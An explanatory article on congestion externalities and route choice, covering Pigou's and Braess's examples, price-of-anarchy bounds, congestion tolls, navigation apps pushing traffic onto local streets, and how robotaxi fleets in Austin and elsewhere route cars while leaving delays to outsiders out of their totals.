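# Competing autonomous fleets on shared roads and the costs borne by people outside them

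## Who chooses the route and who bears the cost

Tesla's driverless taxis covered 438,000 miles in Austin, Texas, in the week ending 18 October 2026. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had averaged about 406,000 miles a week there that spring, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Each company's software chooses the streets its own cars use, and other people in Austin drive, cycle and live on those streets too.

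Congestion is a cost that road users impose on one another. A car that joins a busy road slows the cars behind it, and its driver has little reason to take their lost time into account. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. Drivers used to choose their routes separately, out of habit or from a map. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze now use live traffic data to plan routes for many drivers at once. A robotaxi company has more control over routes than a navigation app does, because its passengers do not drive.

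An *operator* is a company or platform that chooses the routes of many vehicles. A *fleet* is all the vehicles that one operator routes to reduce their total or average travel time, or to serve another of the operator's aims. A *non-participant* is anyone who bears a cost of that routing but is not the operator's customer.

### Three aims in choosing a route

An *independent driver* picks the fastest route for their own trip alone, with or without an app. Ten thousand people who follow the same navigation app are still independent drivers if it offers each of them the fastest trip available at that moment. One company computes all their routes, but it doesn't lengthen one driver's trip to shorten another's.

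An operator that minimises its fleet's total travel time will delay some of its cars if the others gain more. Suppose a hundred of its cars are heading for the same bridge. If sending thirty by a slower crossing saves the other seventy more time in total than the thirty lose, the operator will do it. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (2024) calls such groups *coordinated fleets* and raises the possibility that providers of routing services will pursue better fleet-wide figures even if this leaves individual users worse off. Robotaxis make this kind of routing practical largely because a passenger, unlike a driver with a phone, can't switch to the quicker route.

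A planner would minimise the total travel time of everyone on the road, including people who are not fleet customers. No real city has such a planner, though a traffic authority with tolls and signals comes nearest. Researchers use the planner mainly as a benchmark for measuring how much time the other two arrangements waste.

Real companies may not fit any of these aims exactly. A robotaxi operator also cares about fares, pickup waits and when its cars charge. But the theory compares these three aims, and they lead to different traffic even on a network of two roads.

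### Pigou's two roads

The example goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who discussed a choice between two roads in 1920; the numbers below are a later simplification. All traffic travels from one origin to one destination by either of two separate roads. This is the smallest case of *parallel roads*, the term for a network of two or more separate roads between the same origin and destination.

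Each road has a *cost function*, which gives its travel time for a given amount of traffic. The wide road takes 1 hour however many cars use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of all traffic uses it, so it takes 12 minutes with a fifth of the traffic and 1 hour with all of it.

Independent drivers all end up on the narrow road. It takes less than an hour as long as anyone is on the wide road, so anyone on the wide road can save time by switching. The switching stops only when x = 1 and every trip takes 1 hour. This is the *user equilibrium*, a traffic pattern in which no independent driver can save time by switching route. It is also called the Wardrop equilibrium, after the English traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop. According to *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021), it assumes that drivers have complete information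 about the available routes and that traffic is stable over time. Navigation apps make the first assumption much more realistic than it was in Wardrop's day.

Now let a planner assign the cars. With a fraction x on the narrow road, the average trip takes

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

The average travel time is smallest at x = 1/2, when half the traffic spends half an hour on the narrow road and the other half spends an hour on the wide one. The average is then 45 minutes. This even split is the *system optimum*, the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time.

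The *price of anarchy* is total travel time at equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. *The Price of Anarchy for Transportation Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2017) uses an equivalent definition. A value of 1 means that independent route choice adds no travel time. Here the value is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3, so independent drivers spend a third more time on the road than they need to.

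The extra time benefits none of the drivers, not even those who insisted on the narrow road. At the system optimum, people on the wide road take an hour, the same as before, and people on the narrow road take half an hour. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) gives an example with ten travellers in which, likewise, nobody has a shorter trip at equilibrium than at the optimum. The optimum still doesn't last if drivers are free to choose, because each person on the wide road could halve their trip by moving to the narrow one.

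The two patterns differ because the decision-makers face different *marginal costs*, meaning the travel time of one more vehicle plus the delay it causes to the vehicles the decision-maker cares about. One more vehicle on the narrow road spends x hours there and, with this cost function, delays the vehicles already on it by another x hours in total. A planner cares about everyone, so the planner's marginal cost is 2x on the narrow road and 1 on the wide road, where an extra car slows nobody. The planner moves cars until 2x = 1, which gives the even split. An independent driver cares only about their own vehicle, so they compare x with 1 and stay on the narrow road.

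*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that any procedure for finding a user equilibrium will also find a system optimum after some easy changes to the network. On Pigou's roads, the change is to replace the narrow road's travel time, x, with 2x and then let drivers choose selfishly. A toll on the narrow road worth half an hour of a driver's time would produce the same split, at least if all drivers valued their time equally.

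The figure of 4/3 is specific to these two roads and these cost functions. The 2017 paper shows that the ratio can be arbitrarily large when some cars take up less road than others, for instance because automated cars can follow one another more closely. The ratio stays bounded if, on every road, the two kinds of car differ by a factor of less than 4 in the delay they add. On networks with more connections than Pigou's, adding a road or opening one to more drivers can make everyone's trip longer at equilibrium, an effect called the *Braess paradox*.

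### Whose delay an operator counts

Suppose a road has 1,000 cars on it: 300 belong to operator A, 200 to operator B, and 500 to independent drivers. If one more car would slow each of them by a tenth of a second, it would cause 100 seconds of delay in total, though the delay to each car would be too short for anyone to notice.

If the extra car belongs to an independent driver, the driver counts none of the 100 seconds of delay. If it belongs to A, A counts the 30 seconds that fall on its other cars, because they lengthen its customers' rides and keep its cars from the next fare. A leaves the other 70 out of the total it is trying to lower, because they fall on people who pay B or pay nobody. B, in the same position, would count 20 seconds and leave out 80, while a planner would count all 100.

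No ill will comes into this. An operator that minimises its fleet's total time leaves out the delay to outsiders because the sum has no term for it, and it would have to want something other than a fast fleet to put one in. (It might: a company that needs a city's goodwill has some reason to care about the city's traffic. That is a different aim, though, and an outsider cannot easily tell from the routes whether a company has it.)

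The *fleet share*, the fraction of all traffic that one fleet controls, therefore matters a great deal. An operator with a single car is in the same position as an independent driver. An operator with every car on the road is in the planner's position, because there are no outsiders to ignore, and *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) accordingly puts the price of anarchy at 1 when one central planner routes all traffic. Between these end points, an increase in fleet share does not necessarily make things better for everybody, because when an operator moves cars off a crowded road, independent drivers and rival fleets will move into the space. The outcome depends on where all of them settle. Researchers call that pattern a *mixed equilibrium*, in which fleets and independent drivers share the roads and none of them gains by changing its routes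 alone.

### The people outside and what they pay

Everything so far has been about minutes. For some non-participants minutes are the main cost, and for others they hardly matter.

| Non-participant | Delay, which travel-time models can include | Costs that such models leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers | Slower trips on roads that a fleet's cars fill | Extra fuel, crash risk |
| Bus passengers | Slower buses, missed connections | Less frequent service, when each bus needs longer for its round |
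| Cyclists and pedestrians | Longer waits at crossings, though most models contain only motor traffic | Crash risk, exhaust |
| Residents of the street | Delay on their own car trips | Noise, pollution, crash risk outside the front door, lost quiet |
| The town that maintains the street | None | Road wear, signs, enforcement |

Travel-time models understate what residents lose to *cut-through traffic*, which is traffic that uses a local street only to avoid a main road. Suppose an app sends 200 cars an hour down a street with thirty households, and each driver saves two minutes. A model will show 400 minutes saved every hour, perhaps a little less if the street gets slow. It will count the households only when the traffic delays them in their own cars.

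The system optimum is the best outcome for a city only in terms of travel time. Suppose the road in Pigou's example that always takes an hour is a winding street past houses and a school. Independent drivers leave it empty, while a planner minimizing total travel time sends half of all the traffic down it. The average trip falls from sixty minutes to forty-five, but whether the city is better off also depends on the value of the lost quiet, which the model doesn't include.

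The costs in the right-hand column can also be lower when a machine drives. Waymo's own analysis puts its cars' injury crashes with pedestrians 93 percent below a benchmark for human drivers, and those with cyclists 86 percent below, over some 270 million miles to the end of June 2026. If that is anywhere near right, a robotaxi on a residential street adds less crash risk than a human driver taking the same detour, but just as much traffic.

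Robotaxis also create a problem that private cars mostly do not, *empty travel*. This is driving by a robotaxi or ride-hailing car with no passenger, to wait, charge or reach the next pickup. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to the state regulator's data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. With no passenger in a hurry, an empty robotaxi's time on the road costs its operator some electricity and perhaps a later fare, but the car takes up as much road as a full one.

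### Operators on the same streets in late 2026

Austin is the clearest American case of several operators in one city. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* lists Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox as deployed, Volkswagen's ADMT and Avride as testing, and Hyundai's Motional as mapping the streets. Waymo and Tesla also both run cars in Dallas.

Since 28 May 2026, companies that run automated vehicles commercially in Texas have needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department (TxDMV, 2026), which publishes a register of their vehicles. On the first day, Waymo had 577 vehicles on the register, Avride 317, Nuro 47 and Zoox 35, according to Quartz (2026). Tesla had 42, as Bloomberg reported in *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). After a batch of registrations on 17 November, Tesla had overtaken Waymo, with 1,507 vehicles to Waymo's 1,321, according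 to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

A car on the Texas register may not be carrying passengers, and the register does not show which city it is in. By late November Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its purpose-built two-seater, and riders had logged 518 of them, as Hale (2026) reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Waymo has probably also registered more cars than it has in service. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a copy of the official record, showed 736 Waymo vehicles on 1 September. Bloomberg's estimates from the same time, which Herger (2026) lists in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, put over 300 in Austin, 100 in Dallas, over 50 in Houston and some dozens in San Antonio, or roughly 500 in total.

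The best figures for the whole United States come from the recall reports that Waymo files with the road-safety regulator, NHTSA. One from late 2025 covers 3,067 vehicles, and a 2026 report on driving systems produced up to 19 May of that year covers 3,871. In September, Bloomberg estimated that Waymo had over 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles.

These fleets are small by the standards of the theory. Tesla's October week in Austin and Waymo's spring average there add up to about 120,000 miles a day, roughly what three or four thousand ordinary American cars would cover. The metropolitan area has well over a million vehicles, so either company's fleet share is far below 1 percent across the city, though it can be much higher on one downtown block on a Saturday night. Navigation apps reach far more drivers, but those drivers still act independently when an app offers each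 of them the fastest trip.

DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October and intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Spread evenly over the 15 American cities where Waymo had deployed cars by August, 20,000 vehicles would be about 1,300 per city, slightly more than San Francisco had in September.

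## Theory: drivers who each take their own fastest route

In the Braess paradox, a new road makes every trip longer. Pigou's two-road network is too simple for this to happen. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess published the standard example in 1968, and it needs only four roads and a shortcut.

### Braess's network, step by step

All traffic goes from one start to one destination, by a northern or a southern route. The northern route begins with a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 1 hour. The southern route has the same two types of road in the opposite order.

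Drivers split evenly. Each narrow road then takes half an hour, so every trip takes 1.5 hours. If more drivers went north, the northern route would slow down and some would move back. The even split is the user equilibrium, and in this network it is also the system optimum.

Now the city opens a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. The link takes no time to travel. The first driver to take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones needs 1/2 + 0 + 1/2 = 1 hour, half an hour less than everyone else.

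Others follow. Suppose a fraction z of the drivers have moved to the shortcut and the rest still split evenly between the old routes. Each narrow road carries z + (1 − z)/2 = (1 + z)/2 of the traffic, which gives these travel times:

- shortcut: (1 + z)/2 + 0 + (1 + z)/2 = 1 + z hours
- either old route: (1 + z)/2 + 1 = 1.5 + z/2 hours

The shortcut is quicker for any z below 1, so drivers keep switching to it until all of them use it and every trip takes 2 hours.

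No driver gains by going back alone. With everyone on the narrow roads, each narrow road takes an hour. A driver who returned to the old northern route would spend an hour on its narrow road and another hour on its wide road, the same 2 hours as the shortcut route. If all the drivers went back together, they would each save half an hour, but then the shortcut would again take only an hour and drivers would start switching to it again.

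Drivers who stay on an old route lose time as soon as the first car takes the shortcut, because that car uses both narrow roads. Drivers on the shortcut save time until half the traffic has joined them, and after that they too spend longer than they did before the link existed. The average trip takes 1.5 + z²/2 hours, so a planner would leave the link empty. The price of anarchy is 2 divided by 1.5, or 4/3, as on Pigou's roads.

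The researchers Cohen and Horowitz built a mechanical version of this effect. A weight hangs from two springs joined by a short taut string, which corresponds to the shortcut, with two slack strings alongside. Cutting the taut string makes the weight rise, because the slack strings tighten and the springs then share the load in parallel.

Live traffic data may not prevent Braess' paradox. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated individual vehicles whose drivers chose routes from their own past trips or from information like that in a navigation app, and the paradox could still occur either way. This fits the arithmetic above, since an app that truthfully reports the fastest route recommends the shortcut to every driver until all of them have taken it.

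### Why the loss stops at a third

Both examples have a price of anarchy of 4/3. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that it is never higher than this when every cost function is a straight line, ax + b, with a and b not negative. The network can have any shape and any number of origins and destinations. The theorem assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, which rules out fleets, and that traffic has settled into a steady pattern. Roughgarden and Tardos suggest that daily rush-hour commuters come closest to this.

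*A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, by Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, gives the shortest proof. For each road, let f be its traffic at equilibrium, with travel time c(f), and g its traffic at the system optimum, with travel time c(g).

Begin by freezing every road's travel time at its equilibrium value, as though extra cars no longer slowed anyone. At those frozen times every driver is already on a fastest route. Moving the drivers to the routes of the system optimum therefore cannot reduce the total:

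sum of f · c(f) ≤ sum of g · c(f), taken over all roads.

The left side is the total travel time at equilibrium. The right side combines the optimum's traffic with the frozen travel times c(f), although each road would take c(g) at the optimum. Where a road has fewer cars at the optimum than at equilibrium, the frozen time is too high, and the right side overcounts by g · (c(f) − c(g)). Where it has more cars, the frozen time is too low or correct, and ignoring any undercount can only make the right side larger. So the equilibrium total is at most the optimum total plus the overcounts.

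With straight lines the overcount on a road is a · g · (f − g). For a given f this is largest when g is half of f, and then it equals af²/4. The equilibrium traffic spends f · c(f) = af² + bf on the same road, so the overcount is never more than a quarter of that. Adding up all the roads gives

equilibrium total ≤ optimum total + ¼ · equilibrium total,

which rearranges to the bound of 4/3. On Pigou's narrow road, f is 1, g is 1/2 and b is 0, so no step of the argument has any slack. That is why so simple an example already reaches the worst case.

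The theorem also limits Braess's paradox. If all traffic shares one origin and one destination, and travel time on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic, opening a road can lengthen everyone's trip by at most a third. Braess's network reaches this limit, with trips lengthening from 1.5 hours to 2.

### Steeper roads

Travel time on a real road barely changes while the road is half empty, then climbs quickly as it fills. Pigou's example can reflect this if the wide road still takes 60 minutes but the narrow road takes 60 minutes times a higher power of x. Independent drivers still all take the narrow road and need 60 minutes, but a planner can now get the average travel time much lower.

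| Narrow road's time, in hours | Share on it at the system optimum | Average trip at the system optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 45 min | 1.33 |
| x² | 58% | 37 min | 1.63 |
| x³ | 63% | 32 min | 1.90 |
| x⁴ | 67% | 28 min | 2.15 |
| x¹⁰ | 79% | 17 min | 3.51 |

These are also the worst cases for all networks whose cost functions are polynomials of the same degree without negative coefficients. Roughgarden (2002) proved in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology* that a complicated network never does worse than two parallel roads if both allow the same kinds of cost function. For degree p, the bound is 1 / (1 − p(p + 1)^(−(p+1)/p)), which grows without limit, roughly like p divided by its natural logarithm.

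Drivers who each take their own fastest route ignore the delay they cause others. If a road's travel time is b + axᵖ, where x is the amount of traffic, each driver loses axᵖ to congestion and adds p times as much to the total delay of everyone else. The two amounts are equal when travel time rises linearly with traffic (p = 1). When p = 4, each driver causes others four times the congestion delay they suffer themselves, and so ignores four-fifths of the combined delay.

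Traffic engineers still commonly model travel time with a fourth-degree function that the US Bureau of Public Roads recommended in 1964. It usually multiplies the time on an empty road by 1 + 0.15(v/C)⁴, where v is the traffic and C the road's capacity. A road that takes ten minutes when empty takes 11.5 minutes at capacity. A driver there loses a minute and a half to congestion and adds a total of six minutes to the other drivers' trips. At one and a half times capacity, these figures rise to about 7.6 and 30 minutes. For models built on this function, the theorem guarantees only that total travel time is at most 2.15 times the minimum possible. The theorem alone therefore doesn't rule out a city where better routing could save more than half of all travel time.

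### An optimum with twice the traffic

A second theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos holds however steeply travel time rises with traffic, provided that it never falls as traffic increases and does not jump. When drivers each take their own fastest route, their total travel time is at most what the total would be if a planner chose the best routes for twice as many drivers making the same trips.

The proof again changes the travel times. It raises any time below a road's equilibrium level to that level, so no road is quicker than at equilibrium, even when empty. Every trip then takes at least as long as it did at equilibrium, so the total travel time for twice the traffic is at least twice the equilibrium total. Raising the times adds at most f · c(f) on each road, or one equilibrium total over the whole network. Subtracting that leaves at least one equilibrium total for the doubled traffic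 at the real travel times.

Pigou's roads with a very high power of x show that the factor of two cannot be reduced in general. Independent drivers spend an hour each. A planner routing twice the traffic can send slightly less than one unit down the narrow road, where it takes almost no time, and the rest down the wide road. The total travel time is then about the same as for the independent drivers.

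The guarantee compares total travel times, so it is weaker than it may sound. In the last example, the planner routes twice as many people in the same total time, so their average trip is half as long. The result is more useful for comparing route control with traffic reduction. Correa and colleagues show that, with straight-line cost functions, a quarter more traffic is enough to cancel everything a planner could gain. With fourth-degree functions, the figure is about 54 percent.

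Drivers also misjudge travel times. Roughgarden and Tardos show that if drivers ignore any saving below some fraction ε of the trip time, the guarantee loosens by a factor of (1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is 1.22 when ε is 10 percent.

### The usual loss is smaller

All of these figures are worst cases, and they come from odd cost functions. In the table above, the narrow road takes no time to drive when it is empty. Real roads take time to drive even when empty, and no choice of routes can save that time.

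Correa and colleagues show that if congestion at most doubles the travel time on every road, the bound for fourth-degree functions falls from 2.15 to 1.365. They cite Texas Transportation Institute figures for 2005, when rush-hour trips took 1.75 times as long as free-flowing ones in Los Angeles, the most congested American city, and 1.48 times as long in the average very large urban area. But those are citywide averages, and the theorem needs the condition to hold on every road, so one badly jammed bridge violates it. They also cite computations by Jahn and co-authors on several realistic networks, in which the highest ratio was 1.15.

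The loss also depends on how much traffic there is. Suppose the total traffic on Pigou's original roads is T instead of 1. Up to T = 1/2, everyone takes the narrow road, as a planner would have them do, so nothing is lost. The price of anarchy then rises to 4/3 at T = 1. Beyond that, drivers spend T hours in total, and a planner could reduce this to T − 1/4. The saving stays at a quarter of an hour while the total grows, so the price of anarchy falls to 1.14 at T = 2 and 1.09 at T = 3.

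*A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (Wu, Möhring and colleagues, 2021) reviews proofs that the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic grows, for a large class of cost functions that includes all polynomials. Self-interested routing is therefore most wasteful at moderate congestion. In a gridlocked city, the problem is a shortage of road, and better routes would not help much.

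Even a ratio near 1 can mean a lot of lost time. At 1.15, better routing would save about five minutes of a 40-minute commute, or some 87,000 hours over a million such trips. A later section covers measurements in real cities, which show whether 1.15 is a fair guess.

### When only some drivers have the app

The models so far assume that every driver knows every road. Navigation apps matter because drivers don't. *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) therefore divides drivers into groups that each know some of the roads. In equilibrium, each driver takes the fastest route they can put together from the roads they know. The paper models getting an app as one group learning of more roads. This is a narrow view of what apps do, since drivers in the model already know the current travel times on their own roads, but it isolates the question of whether a group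 that learns of new roads can end up with longer trips.

An example from the paper, with its units converted to minutes and thousands of cars, shows that it can. Drivers can take a direct road, E, or go through a junction halfway. Roads A and B lead to the junction, and roads C and D lead on from it. One group of 3,250 drivers knows B, C and E, and another group of 1,000 knows A, D and E.

| Road | Minutes with x thousand cars | Cars before | Minutes before | Cars after | Minutes after |
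|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5x | 1,000 | 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| B | 7.5 + 10x | 750 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| C | 13.3x | 750 | 10 | 1,500 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| E | 10x | 2,500 | 25 | 2,750 | 27.5 |

Before the app, every trip takes 25 minutes, whether by A then D, by B then C, or by the direct road, E. The larger group then learns about road A from the app. The first driver to take A then C arrives in 15 minutes. Others copy, and both roads fill up. The smaller group finds A slower than before and moves to E, which slows E as well. When the switching stops, D, the only road whose travel time doesn't depend on traffic, is empty, and every trip takes 27.5 minutes, including those of the people who got the app.

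Acemoglu and colleagues then worked out exactly which networks are safe from this. With one origin and one destination, the safe networks are those made of one or more blocks placed end to end, where every route through a block has at least one road that no other route through it uses. Parallel roads meet this condition, but few real street networks do. Acemoglu and colleagues take this as a warning that route guidance may make traffic worse. If the only change is that the last uninformed group learns every road, the set of safe networks grows to all those immune to the ordinary Braess paradox.

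The theorem guarantees that an unsafe network has *some* cost functions for which the app backfires. It does not establish whether an actual city's cost functions are among them, and Acemoglu and colleagues list that likelihood as an open question. Whether the app backfires also depends on how performance is defined. *How does information affect asymmetric congestion games?* (2019) shows that ring-shaped networks are also safe, and that under another simple definition of performance, closer to the one in the original Braess paradox, no network suffers the effect.

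The old limits on the total loss still hold. With straight-line cost functions, the total is at most a third above the best a planner could do while keeping each group to the roads it knows. But a limit on the total does not protect any particular group, as another example in the paper shows. On Pigou's roads, suppose one driver in ten knows only the narrow road. At equilibrium everyone takes an hour. At the optimum half the traffic uses the narrow road, including the drivers who know no other, and takes half an hour. Self-interested routing therefore doubles those drivers' travel time while raising the total by only a third.

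### Apps that move traffic onto local streets

In the models so far, a minute of driving on a motorway counts the same as a minute outside somebody's house, and roads differ only in their cost functions. *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016), by a group at Berkeley, models where cars go when two kinds of driver share a network. App users choose the route with the shortest travel time. The others know little about small roads or current traffic, so they favour high-capacity roads, which they think of as safe and quick. In equilibrium, neither kind of driver can switch to a route they would consider better. The team applied this model to a road map of Los Angeles, with data on where trips begin and end, and then raised the share of app users step by step (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017, slides for *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled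 Applications*).

As more drivers used the apps, average travel time and total miles driven fell, but traffic rose in the cities that border the highways. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) reprints the figures. App routing could add up to 340,000 vehicle-miles an hour on local roads, a threefold increase, while high-capacity roads lost only 10 percent of theirs. Small streets normally carry so little traffic that a tenth of the highway traffic is enough to overwhelm them. The share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on low-capacity roads also rose sharply.

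These results are computed equilibria, not traffic counts, and they depend heavily on the assumption that only app users choose freely between highways and side streets. Under that assumption, turning other drivers into app users is bound to push cars off the highway when it is slow. The size of the shift depends on how strongly the remaining drivers prefer big roads, which the model sets through a penalty they attach to small ones, so the direction of the shift is more believable than the factor of three.

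Acemoglu and colleagues show that apps can increase travel time on almost any network, though this does not happen in the Los Angeles model. That model does show heavier traffic on side streets, which harms residents in a way the price of anarchy does not measure. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 90 news articles about incidents caused by navigation technology and found both congestion and safety problems in local communities. Newspapers report on streets where people complain, so the articles are better evidence of what kinds of harm occur than of how often.

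### A toll for the delay a driver causes

Independent drivers ignore the delay they cause others, and the classic remedy is to charge them for it. The toll on a road is the marginal cost minus the driver's own travel time, both calculated at the system optimum. On Pigou's narrow road, the delay to others is x hours and x = 1/2 at the optimum, so the toll is worth half an hour.

A driver then compares x + 1/2 on the narrow road with 1 on the wide road, so drivers stop switching when they are split evenly between the two. Tolls also work on Braess's network. A toll worth half an hour on each narrow road makes the shortcut cost more than the old routes as soon as anyone uses it, so nobody does, and the city doesn't need to close it.

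The toll alone makes no driver better off. Those on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road take half an hour and pay a toll worth the other half. The whole gain is in the toll revenue. Suppose 10,000 drivers value an hour at $20. The toll is $10, half of them pay it, and the city collects $50,000. If the city returns the money equally, each driver gains $5, the value of the 15 minutes the average driver saves. If it spends the money on something the drivers don't care about, they gain nothing.

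Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved in 1956 that such tolls produce the system optimum when all drivers value time alike (recounted in Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, 2009). Later work extended the result to drivers who value time differently, first for a single origin and destination and then for general networks. Differences between drivers therefore don't rule out a perfect toll, but they affect who benefits. If half the drivers value an hour at $30 and the other half at $10, a $10 toll still splits the traffic evenly. Those who value time more take the fast road and each come out $5 ahead, while the others take the slow road and gain nothing unless the city shares the revenue.

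The toll also has to change with conditions. Suppose roadworks lengthen the trip on the wide road to an hour and a half. The best split now puts three-quarters of the traffic on the narrow road, which requires a toll worth 45 minutes. If the city leaves the toll at 30 minutes, all the drivers go back to the narrow road, as they would with no toll. An authority therefore needs to know the cost functions and the traffic on every road at every hour to set the tolls exactly right.

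A toll that charges only for delay can push traffic onto roads where it does other harm. If the road that always takes an hour is a residential street, the half-hour toll on the narrow road sends half of all traffic down that street. A second toll, on the street, can correct this if it equals the harm each car does there. If that harm is worth half an hour of a driver's time, the best split leaves a quarter of the cars on the street, with tolls of 45 minutes on the narrow road and 30 on the street. If it is worth a full hour, the street should carry no through traffic, as was the case when drivers chose their own routes without tolls.

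## Theory: fleets that each minimise their own total time

On parallel roads, total travel time with fleets falls between what a planner would achieve and what independent drivers would produce, because each operator counts some of the delay its cars cause. On other networks, a fleet can push total travel time above what independent drivers would produce, and it can even lengthen its own customers' trips.

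### The conditions for a mixed equilibrium

Patrick Harker, an American operations researcher, set out the conditions in 1988. On a road with total traffic x and travel time c(x), the slope c′(x) is the time by which one more car slows each car already there.

- An independent driver compares roads by travel time, c(x), and uses a road only if no other is quicker.
- A fleet with traffic f on the road compares roads by its own marginal cost, c(x) + f · c′(x), where the second term is the delay to its own cars.

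In a mixed equilibrium, a fleet's marginal cost is the same on all the roads it uses and no lower on any road it avoids. Otherwise it could save time by moving a car to another road. The marginal cost of a route with several roads is the sum of the marginal costs on those roads. Setting f to zero gives the independent driver's rule, and setting f equal to x gives the planner's.

Routes with equal marginal costs usually have unequal travel times, so two customers of the same fleet who start the same trip at the same moment may arrive at different times. This never happens to two independent drivers in equilibrium.

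Each fleet takes everyone else's routes as given when it makes this comparison. It does not account for outsiders moving into the space its cars leave, and this omission causes several of the odd results below.

### Fleets on Pigou's two roads

When everyone takes Pigou's narrow road, the trip takes an hour. If 40 percent of the drivers become one fleet, one more fleet car on the narrow road at first adds 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 hours to the fleet's total time, against 1 hour on the wide road, so the fleet moves cars across. It stops when half its cars have moved. The narrow road then carries 0.8 of all traffic, including 0.2 from the fleet, so one more fleet car there adds 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 hour, the same as on the wide road. The independent drivers stay on the narrow road because it takes 0.8 hours, which is still quicker than 1.

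The fleet's members now average 0.90 hours. Those on the wide road take an hour, as they did before, and the others take 0.8. All the outsiders take 0.80. The fleet did the work, and the outsiders got twice the saving per head. The same calculation for other divisions of the traffic gives these averages, in hours:

| Who controls the traffic | Share on the narrow road | Fleet members | Independent drivers | Everyone |
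|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers only | 100% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One fleet of 40% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Two fleets of 40% each | 73% | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| One fleet of 80% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| One fleet of 100% | 50% | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

Two fleets of 40 percent save less time than one of 80 percent because each ignores the delay it causes to the other's cars. If they merged, their members would save about one more minute per trip and independent drivers eight more. A single fleet with share s of traffic shortens its members' trips by s/4 of an hour and independent drivers' trips by s/2. At a share of 1 percent, that is 9 seconds for a member and 18 for an independent driver.

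Splitting the traffic among more fleets moves the result back towards that of independent driving. If fleets of equal size control all the traffic, the average trip takes 45 minutes with one fleet, 46.7 with two, 48.8 with three and 55 with ten.

### Why outsiders gain most on parallel roads

Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, proved that on any number of parallel roads, if fleets change the traffic at all, every fleet and every independent driver has a shorter average trip than they would without fleets. Independent drivers do at least as well as any fleet, and a small fleet does at least as well as a larger one.

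To see why independent drivers gain, let W be the travel time at the user equilibrium, when nobody belongs to a fleet. If one road gains traffic once fleets form, another must lose it. The road that loses traffic was in use before, so it took exactly W, and now it takes less. Independent drivers use only the quickest roads, so their trips now take less than W.

If the largest fleet uses both a road that gained traffic and one that lost it, its marginal cost is the same on both. Travel time is longer on the road that gained traffic, so the other part of the marginal cost, the delay that an extra car causes to the fleet, must be smaller there. If everyone returned to the old pattern, the outsiders would leave roads where they delay the fleet little and join roads where they delay it more, so the fleet would lose time. It would lose more when its own cars went back, since it had chosen their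 roads to minimise its total time. Its cars would then take W each, so they were taking less than W before the return.

The theorem needs one origin, one destination and separate roads between them. Travel times must rise strictly with traffic, without jumps, and the rate of increase must not fall as traffic builds up. Pigou's wide road always takes an hour, so it breaks the requirement that travel times rise strictly, although the table shows the same pattern there. Wan cites an earlier theorem by Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler that allows such flat roads but covers only the total travel time. Several bridges over a river are about as close as a city gets to parallel roads, but the approaches to the bridges cross and merge.

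### Fleets too small to change anything

Even a tiny fleet reduces total travel time on Pigou's roads, because the wide road is empty until the fleet arrives. If independent drivers already use both roads and a fleet moves a few cars from the first to the second, the second becomes slightly slower, and independent drivers there switch to the first until the times are equal again. Different cars are then on each road, but the number of cars on each and the travel times are the same as before.

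An example from Wan shows when a fleet becomes large enough to change travel times. Two roads have travel times x + 10 and 10x + 1, where x is the traffic on each road, and total traffic is 1. At the user equilibrium, the first road carries 1/11 of the traffic and both roads take about 10.09. An extra car slows the others ten times as much on the second road, so a fleet equalises its marginal costs by putting ten of its cars on the first road for each one on the second. While the fleet is small, independent drivers switch to the second road to offset this, and travel times stay the same. Once the fleet controls a tenth of all traffic, its cars make up all the traffic on the first road. No independent drivers are left there to switch, so any further growth in the fleet changes the travel times.

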